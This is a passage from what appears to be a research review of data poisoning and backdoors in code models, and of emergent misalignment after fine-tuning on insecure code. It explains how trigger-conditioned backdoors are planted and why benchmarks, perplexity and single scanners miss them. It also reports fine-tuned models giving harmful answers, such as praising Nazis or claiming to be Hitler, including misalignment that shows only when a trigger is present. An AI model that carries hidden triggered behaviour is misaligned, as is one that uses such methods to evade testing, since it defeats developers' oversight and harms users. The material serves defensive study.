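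Here "vulnerable" refers only to the planted weakness, and the model was trained to have a low rate of it without the trigger. That low rate therefore can't show that poison stays local on its own. The formula leaves out every other weakness, so the model could produce more of those without lowering its score.

HumanEval is a poor way to detect such changes because insecure code can still pass its tests. It also has only 164 problems. If we treat them as a random sample, a score of 85% has a 95% margin of error of about ±5.5 points. Comparing two models on the same problems is more precise but can still miss a small loss.

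Measures of how well a model predicts ordinary code can also miss the effects of poisoning. In the preprint on multiple triggers, the most heavily poisoned model with comment triggers had a perplexity of 2.72 on clean code, compared with 2.71 for the clean model, yet it wrote planted code in response to about one clean prompt in six. Almost every token in the test code was unrelated to the planted behaviour, so perplexity barely changed.

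Security scanners help, but they detect only the vulnerabilities their rules cover. Tran and colleagues used the CodeQL scanner both to select vulnerable training examples and to score the finished models. When they ran another scanner, Meta's CodeShield, on vulnerable code from their smaller model, it caught about 74% of the command injections but none of the code with improper input validation, path traversal or cross-site scripting. Anyone using only CodeShield would have concluded that three of the four backdoors had no effect.

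A better test of locality would train two copies of the same model on the same programs, using insecure versions for one copy and secure versions for the other. The researchers would then compare the models on prompts with the trigger, with text resembling the trigger, and with neither, and check for several weaknesses besides the planted one. They would also have to repeat the training a few times, since the difference between two runs can be larger than the side effect they are trying to measure.

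## Why does narrow poisoning usually stay narrow?

In most poisoning experiments, training a code model on one insecure pattern has had a narrow effect, although it has often spread to similar triggers or closely related choices. The training could have made the pattern more likely everywhere, because the model uses many of the same weights for everything it writes. Several causes probably keep the effect narrow, and they are easiest to see in a model with only two weights.

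### A two-weight model

Suppose the model only has to choose between secure and insecure code. The log-odds of insecure code are a + b when the trigger is present and a when it is absent. At the start, a = −5 and b = 0, so the model writes insecure code 0.7% of the time with or without the trigger.

Each poisoned example pairs the trigger with insecure code. The weight a affects the model's output with or without the trigger, while b affects it only when the trigger is present. Raising either weight helps the model fit a poisoned example equally well, so training raises both by the same amount. That amount is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the insecure code. A clean counterpart, which is a similar example with secure code and no trigger, lowers a and leaves b unchanged.

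| Training | a | b | Insecure with trigger | Insecure without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Poison with clean counterparts | −5 | 9 | 98% | 0.7% |
| Poison alone | −0.5 | 4.5 | 98% | 38% |

The two trained models respond to the trigger equally often, so the attack success rate doesn't distinguish them. But the model trained only on poisoned examples also writes insecure code in 38% of ordinary cases.

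In a real training run, a wouldn't stay at −5. The first poisoned example pushes it up with a force of 0.993, while a clean one pushes it down with only 0.007. With equal numbers of each and very small steps, the untriggered rate climbs to about 13%, then falls to about 3% by the time the triggered rate reaches 98%. With 99 clean examples for each poisoned one, the untriggered rate never goes much above 1% and ends well below the original 0.7%. Schuster and colleagues and Tran and colleagues saw something similar, in that some of their poisoned models wrote safer code than the original when the trigger was absent.

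The toy model leaves out a lot. It has a ready-made weight for the trigger, whereas a language model has to learn which part of the input matters. It has only one behaviour, so it can't show damage to other security choices or to general ability. It also gives every prompt the same starting odds and uses the same step size for both weights, while real training often rescales the step for each weight.

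### Clean examples that hold ordinary behaviour in place

Most backdoor experiments deliberately include clean counterparts, such as the unpoisoned questions in the capital-cities example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Zhan and colleagues' paired agent sessions, and the secure half of Tran and colleagues' training set.

The closest comparison comes from Schuster and colleagues' autocomplete attacks. The insecure suggestions stayed almost entirely within the targeted repositories when the fine-tuning examples taught the secure option elsewhere, but they spread to other code when the attacker could only add files to the training data. The two attacks also differed in other ways, so the secure examples may not fully explain the different results.

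*Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested models trained on a mixture of narrow bad data, such as insecure code, and benign data. The mixture could hide broad misbehaviour without removing it. The models behaved well in typical tests but misbehaved when the prompt contained cues from the bad training data. In the toy model's terms, the benign data lowered a but left b high.

The clean examples mixed in with the poison are the best-supported explanation, because the mechanism is simple and the results agree with it. However, these studies don't include a run with the same poison and no clean examples, which would show how much the clean examples contribute. Clean examples also protect only the behaviour they cover. For example, a thousand secure database queries do little to preserve the model's use of a strong encryption mode.

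### A cue the model can recognise

The toy model treats the trigger as simply present or absent, but some triggers stand out more than others. To represent this, let the log-odds be a + bx when the trigger is present, where x is how strongly the trigger registers. The push on b is then x times the push on a. If the training data contains only poison and training continues until the triggered rate is 98%, the results are:

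| Strength of the trigger (x) | Final a | Insecure without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −3.2 | 4% |
| 1 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 90% |

When the trigger is faint, training mostly changes *a*, which affects every input. Consistent with this, Tran and colleagues found that less distinctive formatting styles produced much more vulnerable code when the trigger was absent.

However, what counts as distinctive depends on the model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) examined this in a small classifier, not a code generator. The main model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned through a LoRA adapter (a set of weights that people can share separately from the model) to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system.

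Lelle added up to 50 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. To make each poisoned example, Lelle copied a hijacking attempt, put a trigger phrase in front that cited one section of a numbered internet standard, and changed the label to harmless. The original attempts stayed in the training set, so every poisoned example had an exact clean counterpart. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on all 60 hijacking attempts in the test set, and accuracy on ordinary test prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poison.

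Lelle then put 42 different phrases in front of the hijacking attempts to find out what the model had learned to recognise. The table shows how often the model labelled the attempts harmless, for some of the types of phrase:

| Phrase in front of the attempt | 15 poisoned examples | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Another standard in the same series, with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% |
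| A standard in the same series, without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Another organisation's standard, with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| A legal citation of similar form | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare words | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The model had learned to respond to the name of the series, not to the structure of a citation. The clean data probably contained few citations, so training on it would not have taught the model to ignore other standards in the series.

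Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, instead learned to respond to the common short word that began the trigger phrase. In the two adapters where the backdoor worked well, phrases that began with the same letters as that word activated it 84% and 90% of the time on average, compared with 6% and 10% for other phrases. One of the phrases that worked was a string of rare words that only happened to begin with those letters.

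A second trigger, made of several common words, stayed narrow in the Qwen model. Close variants worked 58% to 70% of the time across three adapters, but no other type of phrase worked more than about 3% of the time. A trigger therefore doesn't need a rare word to have a narrow effect. Lelle suggests that the Qwen model had to combine several words because no single one stood out, but can't yet explain why the two models came to rely on different parts of the first trigger.

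There is good evidence, some of it from code generators, that a recognisable cue helps keep the effects of poisoning local. But nobody can yet predict from a trigger which part of it a given model will learn.

### Do triggered inputs use a separate part of the model?

In the two-weight model, poison spreads because triggered and ordinary inputs share the weight a. In a large model, overlap between the gradients from the two kinds of input plays the same role. By the earlier formula for forgetting, if the two gradients are at right angles, a small step that strengthens the backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour unchanged, even without clean examples to protect it.

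A linear model shows how poisoning could stay narrow. It gives an input x the score w · x, where w is its list of weights. If poisoning adds c times a direction u to w, the score changes by c(u · x), so an ordinary input with no component along u keeps its original score. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can plant a backdoor in a linear model with limited harm to the clean task, and extends the attack to a simple kind of neural network. It also cites earlier work that identified orthogonal gradients as a key feature of backdoors.

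Evidence from language models is mixed. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model change language. In the middle layers, the trigger's signal was orthogonal to the direction that normally represents the text's language. Linear probes still classified the text as English well into the later layers, so the backdoor seems to have worked separately from that direction through much of the network.

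In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the backdoors they studied took over existing language components instead of building new ones. They planted language-switching backdoors during pretraining in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, then looked for the attention heads (parts of a layer that move information between tokens) that respond to the trigger. They compared the top ten with the top ten heads for ordinary output language. Shared heads made up 18% to 43% of the distinct heads across both lists, which works out to three to six shared heads out of ten.

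The two findings can both be true because one attention head can carry several signals in different directions. But shared heads weaken the argument that backdoors stay narrow because they use separate components.

Neither study involved code. Zhan and colleagues did measure gradients in coding agents, and found that the clean data's gradient slightly opposed the backdoor's. But they measured this after planting the backdoor, so the results don't show how much the gradients overlapped while the models were learning it.

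### Traces of poison inside code models

If a poisoned model processes triggered code differently from other code, the difference should show in its activations. In *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations*, Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2024) looked for this difference in CodeBERT, an older 12-layer code model that they fine-tuned to classify programs as defective or not. The attack used renamed variables as triggers and succeeded 99.22% of the time. The poisoned model's accuracy was 62.30%, compared with 63.10% for a clean model.

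Hussain and colleagues sorted each layer's activations into 50 clusters. In the lower six layers, triggered programs appeared in all the clusters, but in the upper six, a large share fell into one. The model's summary representations of the triggered programs also formed about five groups, in line with the five types of trigger. The same programs showed no such pattern in a clean model. The attention weights barely differed between the poisoned and clean models.

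The poisoned model had therefore learned to separate triggered programs from others, as expected if the poison relied on a recognisable cue. But this separation may be a result of the backdoor rather than the reason it stayed narrow, because a classifier's upper layers tend to group inputs that get the same answer. Accuracy of 63% on a yes-or-no question is also not far above guessing, so the poison had little ordinary performance to damage.

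A further test suggests that the backdoor and the ordinary task relied on some of the same weights. The researchers reset attention weights that had changed by more than a certain ratio during fine-tuning. At the strictest setting, the attack success rate fell to 82.78% and accuracy to 60.07%. Accuracy lost about 18% of its margin over the 50% that guessing would achieve, and the attack success rate lost about 17%. This comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the reset weights served only the backdoor.

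The July 2026 preprint on comment and structural triggers reports that, compared with clean fine-tuning, comment triggers mostly changed the attention weights in a code model's upper layers, while structural triggers mostly changed the feed-forward weights, which process each token separately, throughout the model. Removing the adapter's changes from 10 of 80 groups of weights nearly eliminated the comment backdoors, and the model predicted clean code as well as before. The comment backdoors therefore depended on a limited set of weights. Those weights may still have had other uses, because the original model could already write ordinary code without the adapter.

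Lelle got a similar result by running 30 triggered prompts through a clean and a poisoned version of the classifier. When Lelle replaced the output of one feed-forward component in four neighbouring layers of the poisoned version with the clean version's output, the attack success rate fell from 73% to 3%. Replacing an attention component never brought it below 47%. But Lelle compared only one pair of models and didn't test whether ordinary classification relied on the same feed-forward component.

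These studies show that researchers can sometimes locate a backdoor inside a model. No one has yet proven the stronger claim that poisoning stays narrow in code models because triggered and ordinary code barely share weights.

### Few poisoned examples against a strong habit

A strong pretrained habit also partly protects ordinary behaviour. If the toy model starts at a = −8 instead of −5 and trains on poison alone until the triggered rate is 98%, the untriggered rate reaches 12% instead of 38%. The untriggered rate also stays lower when there is too little poison to fully train the triggered behaviour. If training from −5 stops when the triggered rate is only 50%, the untriggered rate is about 8%.

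Lelle's results follow this pattern, with the effect becoming broader as the backdoor became stronger. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 25% of the time and related standards worked 16% of the time. With 25 examples, those rates rose to 100% and 92%. In the July preprint, the false triggering rate also rose with the amount of poison.

But even a few poisoned examples can have a large effect. In Lelle's experiments, 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 31% in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

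Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, provide earlier evidence against this explanation. They fine-tuned models based on T5, a language model from 2019, on many tasks at once. In one experiment, they paired a trigger, an insulting phrase about an actor, with positive labels. After about 100 such examples, the models often classified negative texts containing the phrase as positive, including in tasks they had not been trained on. Wan and colleagues note that so few examples could override a very strong association from pretraining.

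The models learned the poison more slowly than the ordinary tasks. In an experiment with a different trigger, a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 21.4% of triggered texts after two passes over the data and 92.8% after ten. After two passes, its accuracy on ordinary tasks was already within 4.5% of its final level. The scarcity of poison seems mainly to affect whether a backdoor works at all. It seems to keep the backdoor narrow only while the backdoor is still weak.

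### Little variety in the poisoned data

Wan and colleagues also tested how the variety of poisoned examples affects how much they harm performance on new tasks. They trained models on 756 language tasks, such as answering questions, and kept 119 others, such as writing titles, for testing. The poison taught the model to repeat a certain name whenever the input contained it. The researchers kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 but spread them over different numbers of training tasks. They measured how far scores on the test tasks fell when the name appeared in the input.

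| Training tasks with poison | Average poisoned examples per task | Drop on test tasks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 378 | 10.6 |
| 18 | 42 | 8.0 to 43.5, depending on the run |
| 36 | 21 | 42.9 to 46.0 |

The clean model lost 8.1 points because inserting the name made some reference answers wrong. Poisoning two tasks added only 2.5 points to that loss, but spreading the same number of poisoned examples over 36 tasks caused a large drop in every run. Wan and colleagues say the poison harmed hundreds of new tasks, although their description of the experiment lists only 119.

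A small change to the toy model shows why variety matters. The model now has one weight for the trigger in general and another for the trigger in each poisoned task. Every poisoned example raises the general weight, but only a task's own examples raise that task's weight. Only the general weight affects new tasks. If the poison covers two tasks equally, the general weight supplies two-thirds of the change in each poisoned task, and if it covers 36, about 97%. The effect of variety was even more abrupt in Wan and colleagues' experiment, where poison in two tasks hardly spread at all.

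Variety made the poison less local only by increasing the number of tasks the backdoor could disrupt. It did not make the backdoor appear in inputs without the trigger name, where the poisoned model scored 47.4, slightly better than the clean model's 46.24.

A similar experiment with code could train one model on insecure programs from a single web framework and another on the same number of insecure programs from twenty frameworks. Tran and colleagues trained a separate model for each weakness, so their results don't show what a more varied set would do. The evidence that variety matters is strong for the older models Wan and colleagues studied, but indirect for code generators.

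### Why poison without a trigger should spread further

With no trigger, x is zero in the toy model, so training changes a but not b. If the training data contains only poison, the trained model writes insecure code 98% of the time on every input.

When poison has no trigger, clean examples contradict it directly instead of teaching the model when to ignore it. Its effect then depends on its share of similar examples, as with any coding habit. Such poison should reach more users than a backdoor but affect each of them less often, unless it makes up most of the examples of that coding choice. Schuster and colleagues' untargeted attack shows that the effect can be serious when the poison is plentiful.

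Real training examples are never identical, though, and the model may use another feature that the poisoned examples share as a cue. If all the insecure programs use one web framework and the clean ones use others, the framework can act as an accidental trigger. The effect stays mostly within that framework but reaches everyone who uses it. The contextual cues in *Conditional misalignment* worked in much the same way.

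Poisoning should spread most when the insecure programs have little in common except being insecure, and the training set has no secure programs from the same settings for contrast. The simplest thing for a model to learn from such a set is to write insecure code in general. It may also learn something broader, such as a persona that would write insecure code for a user who hadn't asked for it.

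## When does training on bad code change behaviour outside code?

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming. This effect, which they named emergent misalignment, is the main counterexample to the view that training on bad code only makes a model's code worse.

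### The insecure-code experiment

The requests came from a dataset that Hubinger and colleagues made for *Sleeper Agents*. In each example, a user asks for help with a Python task and the assistant supplies code with a vulnerability. The user hasn't asked for insecure code, and the assistant gives no warning. According to *Conditional misalignment*, the trained model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, none of which appeared in the training data.

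*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues scored the answers. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how harmless and well-intentioned it was) and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

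By this measure, 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight questions were misaligned, compared with 6% of its answers to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the eight questions were chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate, and even at 20%, most answers were acceptable.

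Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure answers to the same requests. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code can't by itself explain the result.

### The same code, requested for teaching

In another control, the assistant gave the same insecure answers, but the user had asked for them for a legitimate purpose such as a security course. Models trained on this version showed no broad misalignment in the standard tests. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference is due to implied intent, since an assistant appears malicious when it slips a vulnerability into ordinary code but not when it provides teaching material on request.

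A simpler possible explanation is that the teaching data causes less harm because it changes the model less. A model that already writes insecure code when asked has less to learn from the teaching examples. If it gives a vulnerable line a probability of 60% after a request for vulnerable code and 1% after an ordinary request, the push from training is 0.4 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The control doesn't distinguish between this explanation and the one based on intent.

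Later tests suggest that the control data can also cause misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports results for GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, trained on the teaching data. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a teaching request like those in training. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with both kinds of prompt. When GPT-4o was trained on the teaching data, only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned with the teaching request.

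Nadaf could not reproduce the contrast in the answers of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The versions trained on ordinary insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and those trained on the teaching data gave 4.5% to 8.0%. Nadaf did find that the first training step shifted probability towards harmful answers slightly more for the ordinary insecure code, as expected, but this effect was too weak to show up in what the model later wrote.

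The control is good evidence that context matters in GPT-4o. It doesn't establish that a harmless stated purpose protects every model.

### Harm that appears only with a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code when the prompt contained a trigger and secure code otherwise. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, but only when the question contained the trigger.

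Like most of the backdoors in code models, this effect appears only when the prompt contains the trigger. But it then extends to subjects that the training data never covered. A tester will see no problem in ordinary conversation without the trigger, and will find only the code vulnerabilities if they use the trigger but test nothing except code.

*Conditional misalignment* describes a similar case without code. GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions (2.9% of the data) whose answers matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer. Most readers would have found each of these 90 examples harmless. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When a later prompt asked for that format, the model claimed to be Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question about its name, and 11% of its answers to the general test questions were misaligned.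 When the prompt didn't ask for the format, the model behaved normally.

The same study also measured how far ordinary helpful conversations in the training data can hide the effect of insecure code. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were misaligned, and fewer than 2.1% of GPT-4.1's. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to write the answer as a Python string:

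| Insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o, misaligned with the instruction | GPT-4.1, misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

In another test, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on this mix gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

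Clean training after the insecure code reduces the problem considerably. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o's rate with the Python instruction fell to 0.41%, still about ten times its rate without the instruction. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, needed far less data to make a misaligned GPT-4o pass their ordinary tests. After 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5%, but that model still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Retraining can therefore remove most of the misalignment outside code while leaving some of the habit of writing insecure code.

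Such rapid recovery needs careful checking. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples removed the misalignment almost immediately, but this was mainly due to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### How common is it?

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest test of how often training on insecure code changes behaviour outside code. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models, the largest with 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another model scored the completions from 0 to 10.

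The effect replicated clearly in GPT-4o. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned than their counterparts trained on secure code in both of two training runs. Three others did so in only one run. Larger models were more susceptible (the correlation with size was 0.67), and DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both have more than 200 billion parameters. But the correlation covers just 13 models, and GPT-4o's size is an estimate.

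Copies of the open models were also saved during training. The table shows the last point at which a model was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart, and how much of the insecure-coding task it had learned by then. Training lasted about 40 steps.

| Model | Run | Last step without a significant effect | Task learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100.0% |
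| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training before broad misalignment appeared and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. GPT-4o's fine-tuning service doesn't provide copies of the model from partway through training, so the researchers instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

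A test with 720 completions can miss a small effect, so the lack of a significant result doesn't rule one out. These completions also contained no coding cues. Schreiber and Goldstein also tried adversarial prompts on the models whose training they had stopped early. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved much like its secure counterpart, but Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained insecure model. Early stopping may therefore have hidden the misalignment in Qwen3-235B without preventing it.

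These rates depend heavily on the kind of training data. When the researchers trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly more misaligned on the same test, and stopping training early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of performance on the training task. However, part of the test concerned human safety, so a model could fail it by doing roughly what it was trained to do.

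*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents EMERGE, a benchmark meant to separate these cases. A change counts as emergent only if the model behaved better before fine-tuning, both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the subject of the training data, and the change isn't just a loss of ability. For example, if a model already flattered users before it was trained on insecure code, continued flattery is an existing fault. If the trained model now writes malware on request, the harmful behaviour has spread within the same domain, and EMERGE leaves such prompts out. If it is newly willing to deceive people about history, the change is emergent.

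EMERGE has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous instructions. Domingues and colleagues used it to test eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. For 12 of those datasets, they also trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls showed almost no increase in misalignment. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could be misaligned in quite different ways, so two studies that both report a 10% rate may not have found the same problem. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so it is unclear how much the results would vary by chance.

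### Does the model adopt a different persona?

Pretraining text contains many kinds of speaker, including villains, fraudsters and internet trolls. On one account, a model represents some of these characters internally, and training on bad answers in one narrow area strengthens a representation that makes those answers more likely. The character also has views about people, money and power, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

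Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for such representations in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many simpler features. They found the features that became more active after training on bad data, then strengthened or weakened each one while the model wrote its answers. Strengthening certain features made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening them made misaligned versions behave better. The most effective feature, which the researchers called a toxic persona, responded mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

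*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from the same method in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text associated with these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

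Nadaf tested whether a model needs such a representation to become misaligned at all. The same response was given to a Qwen model twice, once with a description of the speaker as reckless and once with a description of the speaker as careful. The differences in the activations supplied a small set of directions, which Nadaf fixed before any training on bad data. During fine-tuning, the activations h at the chosen layers then became

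h′ = h − U Uᵀ h

where the columns of U are the persona directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. The subtraction removes whatever part of h lies along those directions and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Change to the 14-billion-parameter model | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Bad-advice training only | 27.7% |
| The same, with persona directions removed during training | 0.0% |
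| The same, with as many random directions removed during training | 27.5% |
| No bad training, with persona directions added while answering | up to 45.4% |

Removing the persona directions only once training had finished reduced the misalignment by 36%. Either the model had by then learned other ways to produce harmful answers, or the later removal was less effective.

This is the strongest evidence for the persona account, but it doesn't show that the persona turns a narrow lesson into a broad one. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow lesson, as its score for giving the bad advice it was being trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. The random directions may also have carried much less of the model's normal activity, which would make removing them less disruptive. And the training data consisted of bad advice rather than insecure code.

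A related experiment had the opposite outcome, so small differences in method can evidently reverse the result. Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt (2026) pushed a 7-billion-parameter model away from its persona direction during training, and broad misalignment rose from 24% to 51%. They think the model learned to compensate for the push.

A model can generalise in this way even when its training data isn't bad. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 measured, factually defensible answers about economics with a right-wing or left-wing slant. The models' answers on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste moved in the same political direction. This fits the idea that a model learns what sort of author would write the examples, although the researchers did not look for a representation of that author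 inside the model.

### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

A model could in principle learn to write insecure code without changing its other behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue that models usually learn a general solution instead, one that also changes behaviour outside code, because it is easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues supported this by measuring how efficient and how stable the two solutions are.

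Suppose training has to raise the log-odds of insecure code by 9. The model has one feature for harmful behaviour in general, which raises the log-odds by 3 per unit of change, and another for insecure code alone, which raises them by 1. The general feature is more efficient because it could produce the whole increase with 3 units of change, while the narrow one would need 9. Gradient descent changes each feature in proportion to its effect, so it changes the general one by 2.7 units and the narrow one by 0.9. The general feature then accounts for 8.1 of the 9, or 90%, and changing it also affects every other subject it is connected to.

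Soligo and colleagues' argument depends on showing that a real model has such an unequal pair of features. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They compared runs that had learned the advice equally well, and none was clearly better aligned on other subjects. This result is consistent with the argument but supports it only weakly, because the search covered one model, one dataset and one kind of change to the training.

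Another kind of change did have an effect. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on bad medical or sports advice and measured how often they gave unsafe answers within that subject (p_in) and outside it (p_out). The two rates roughly followed a line:

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, α sets the height of the line, and β is its slope, which determines how fast unsafe answers spread as the model learns the task. When the researchers trained all the layers, changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA rank moved the models along the line but barely changed the line, so a model whose unsafe answers spread less had usually learned less of the task.

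Training only the last three layers made the line flatter. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself questions, the slope β was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when only the first three layers were trained. If α were −1 in both cases, a value assumed here for illustration, a model that gives unsafe medical answers 93% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself answers 32% of the time with the last three layers trained and 47% with the first three.

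So narrower solutions exist, at least for advice, but ordinary training of the whole model tends not to produce them. The results may also explain why early stopping worked for insecure code but not for medical advice in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment. With advice, the narrow and broad behaviour increase together from the start, whereas a model seems able to learn most of the coding task before the broad behaviour appears. Nobody has tested whether training only the last layers would also confine the effects of insecure code.

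### Does the harm spread by similarity?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that talk of an evil persona makes an ordinary process sound mysterious. In their view, the training affects prompts that the original model represents similarly to the training prompts, and the effect weakens as that similarity decreases.

Researchers recorded the original model's activations for 822 test prompts and for the training prompts. They defined a test prompt's distance as one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average activations of the training prompts. They then trained the model on bad data and scored its answers for harmfulness. Test prompts closer to the training prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before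 the models were trained on the bad data, the correlation was −0.07, so the closer prompts were not simply more likely to get harmful answers in the first place.

The correlation of −0.73 probably overstates how well distance predicts any one answer. The researchers averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts with similar distances, which removes much of the variation, and reported the layer with the strongest correlation in each case. Still, the correlation was negative in all 12 cases and held across many layers.

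In a second experiment, Li and colleagues changed the format of the data but kept its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. The code format produced less misalignment on general questions than the advice format every time, by 52.5% on average. This helps explain why training on insecure code often does less harm outside its own subject than training on bad advice, and why telling the model to answer as a Python string brings so much of the harm back.

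Similarity between training and test prompts explains where the effect appears better than it explains what the effect is. The secure-code control used the same requests, so its prompts were just as similar to every test question, but it didn't make models harmful. The training answers must therefore determine how behaviour changes, while prompt similarity affects how far the change spreads.

Li and colleagues also consider their results evidence against the persona account. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions associated with misalignment from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77. The insecure-code direction was almost unrelated to the medical one, with a cosine similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model worse. Models that were only told to act evil showed no relationship between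 distance and harmfulness.

These results count against the idea that any bad training makes a single evil persona take over the whole model in the same way. They are compatible with several personas, each more active in some contexts than others. Nadaf found that three models trained on different kinds of bad advice changed in much the same direction, but that comparison included no model trained on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found the toxic persona feature in models trained on code, but those models also had the most unusual combination of active features.

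### Has the model forgotten its safety training?

The original model may have learned harmful behaviour in pretraining that later safety training suppressed. Further fine-tuning could then undo some of that suppression through catastrophic forgetting, without having to teach the model anything new about being harmful.

Some of the evidence is consistent with forgetting. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment during the insecure-code training (correlation −0.60). They warn that such models might be more sensitive to any fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues trained models on real answers to chemistry questions. The answers with the most downvotes caused more broad misalignment, but even the most popular answers caused some, which forgetting could explain.

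A more direct test of whether fine-tuning simply uncovers old behaviour compared misaligned models with their pretrained versions from before any safety training. If it does, the two should do badly on the same questions. On two large sets of questions, the correlation between their scores averaged about 0.30, so one model's scores account for about 9% of the variation in the other's. Their average scores usually differed too.

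Forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because training on secure code should cause about as much forgetting as training on insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues also repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Supervised fine-tuning on bad data made it about as misaligned as the normal version, although it had no refusal training to forget. When they used reinforcement learning on a different model, the version without safety training became more misaligned than the version with it.

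Forgetting therefore has the weakest support of the four explanations as the main cause. The other three overlap. A persona could be the general feature that makes the broad lesson easy to learn, and similarity between prompts could determine when that feature becomes active. No experiment has varied all of them in the same model with insecure code.

### How the training differs from ordinary code poisoning

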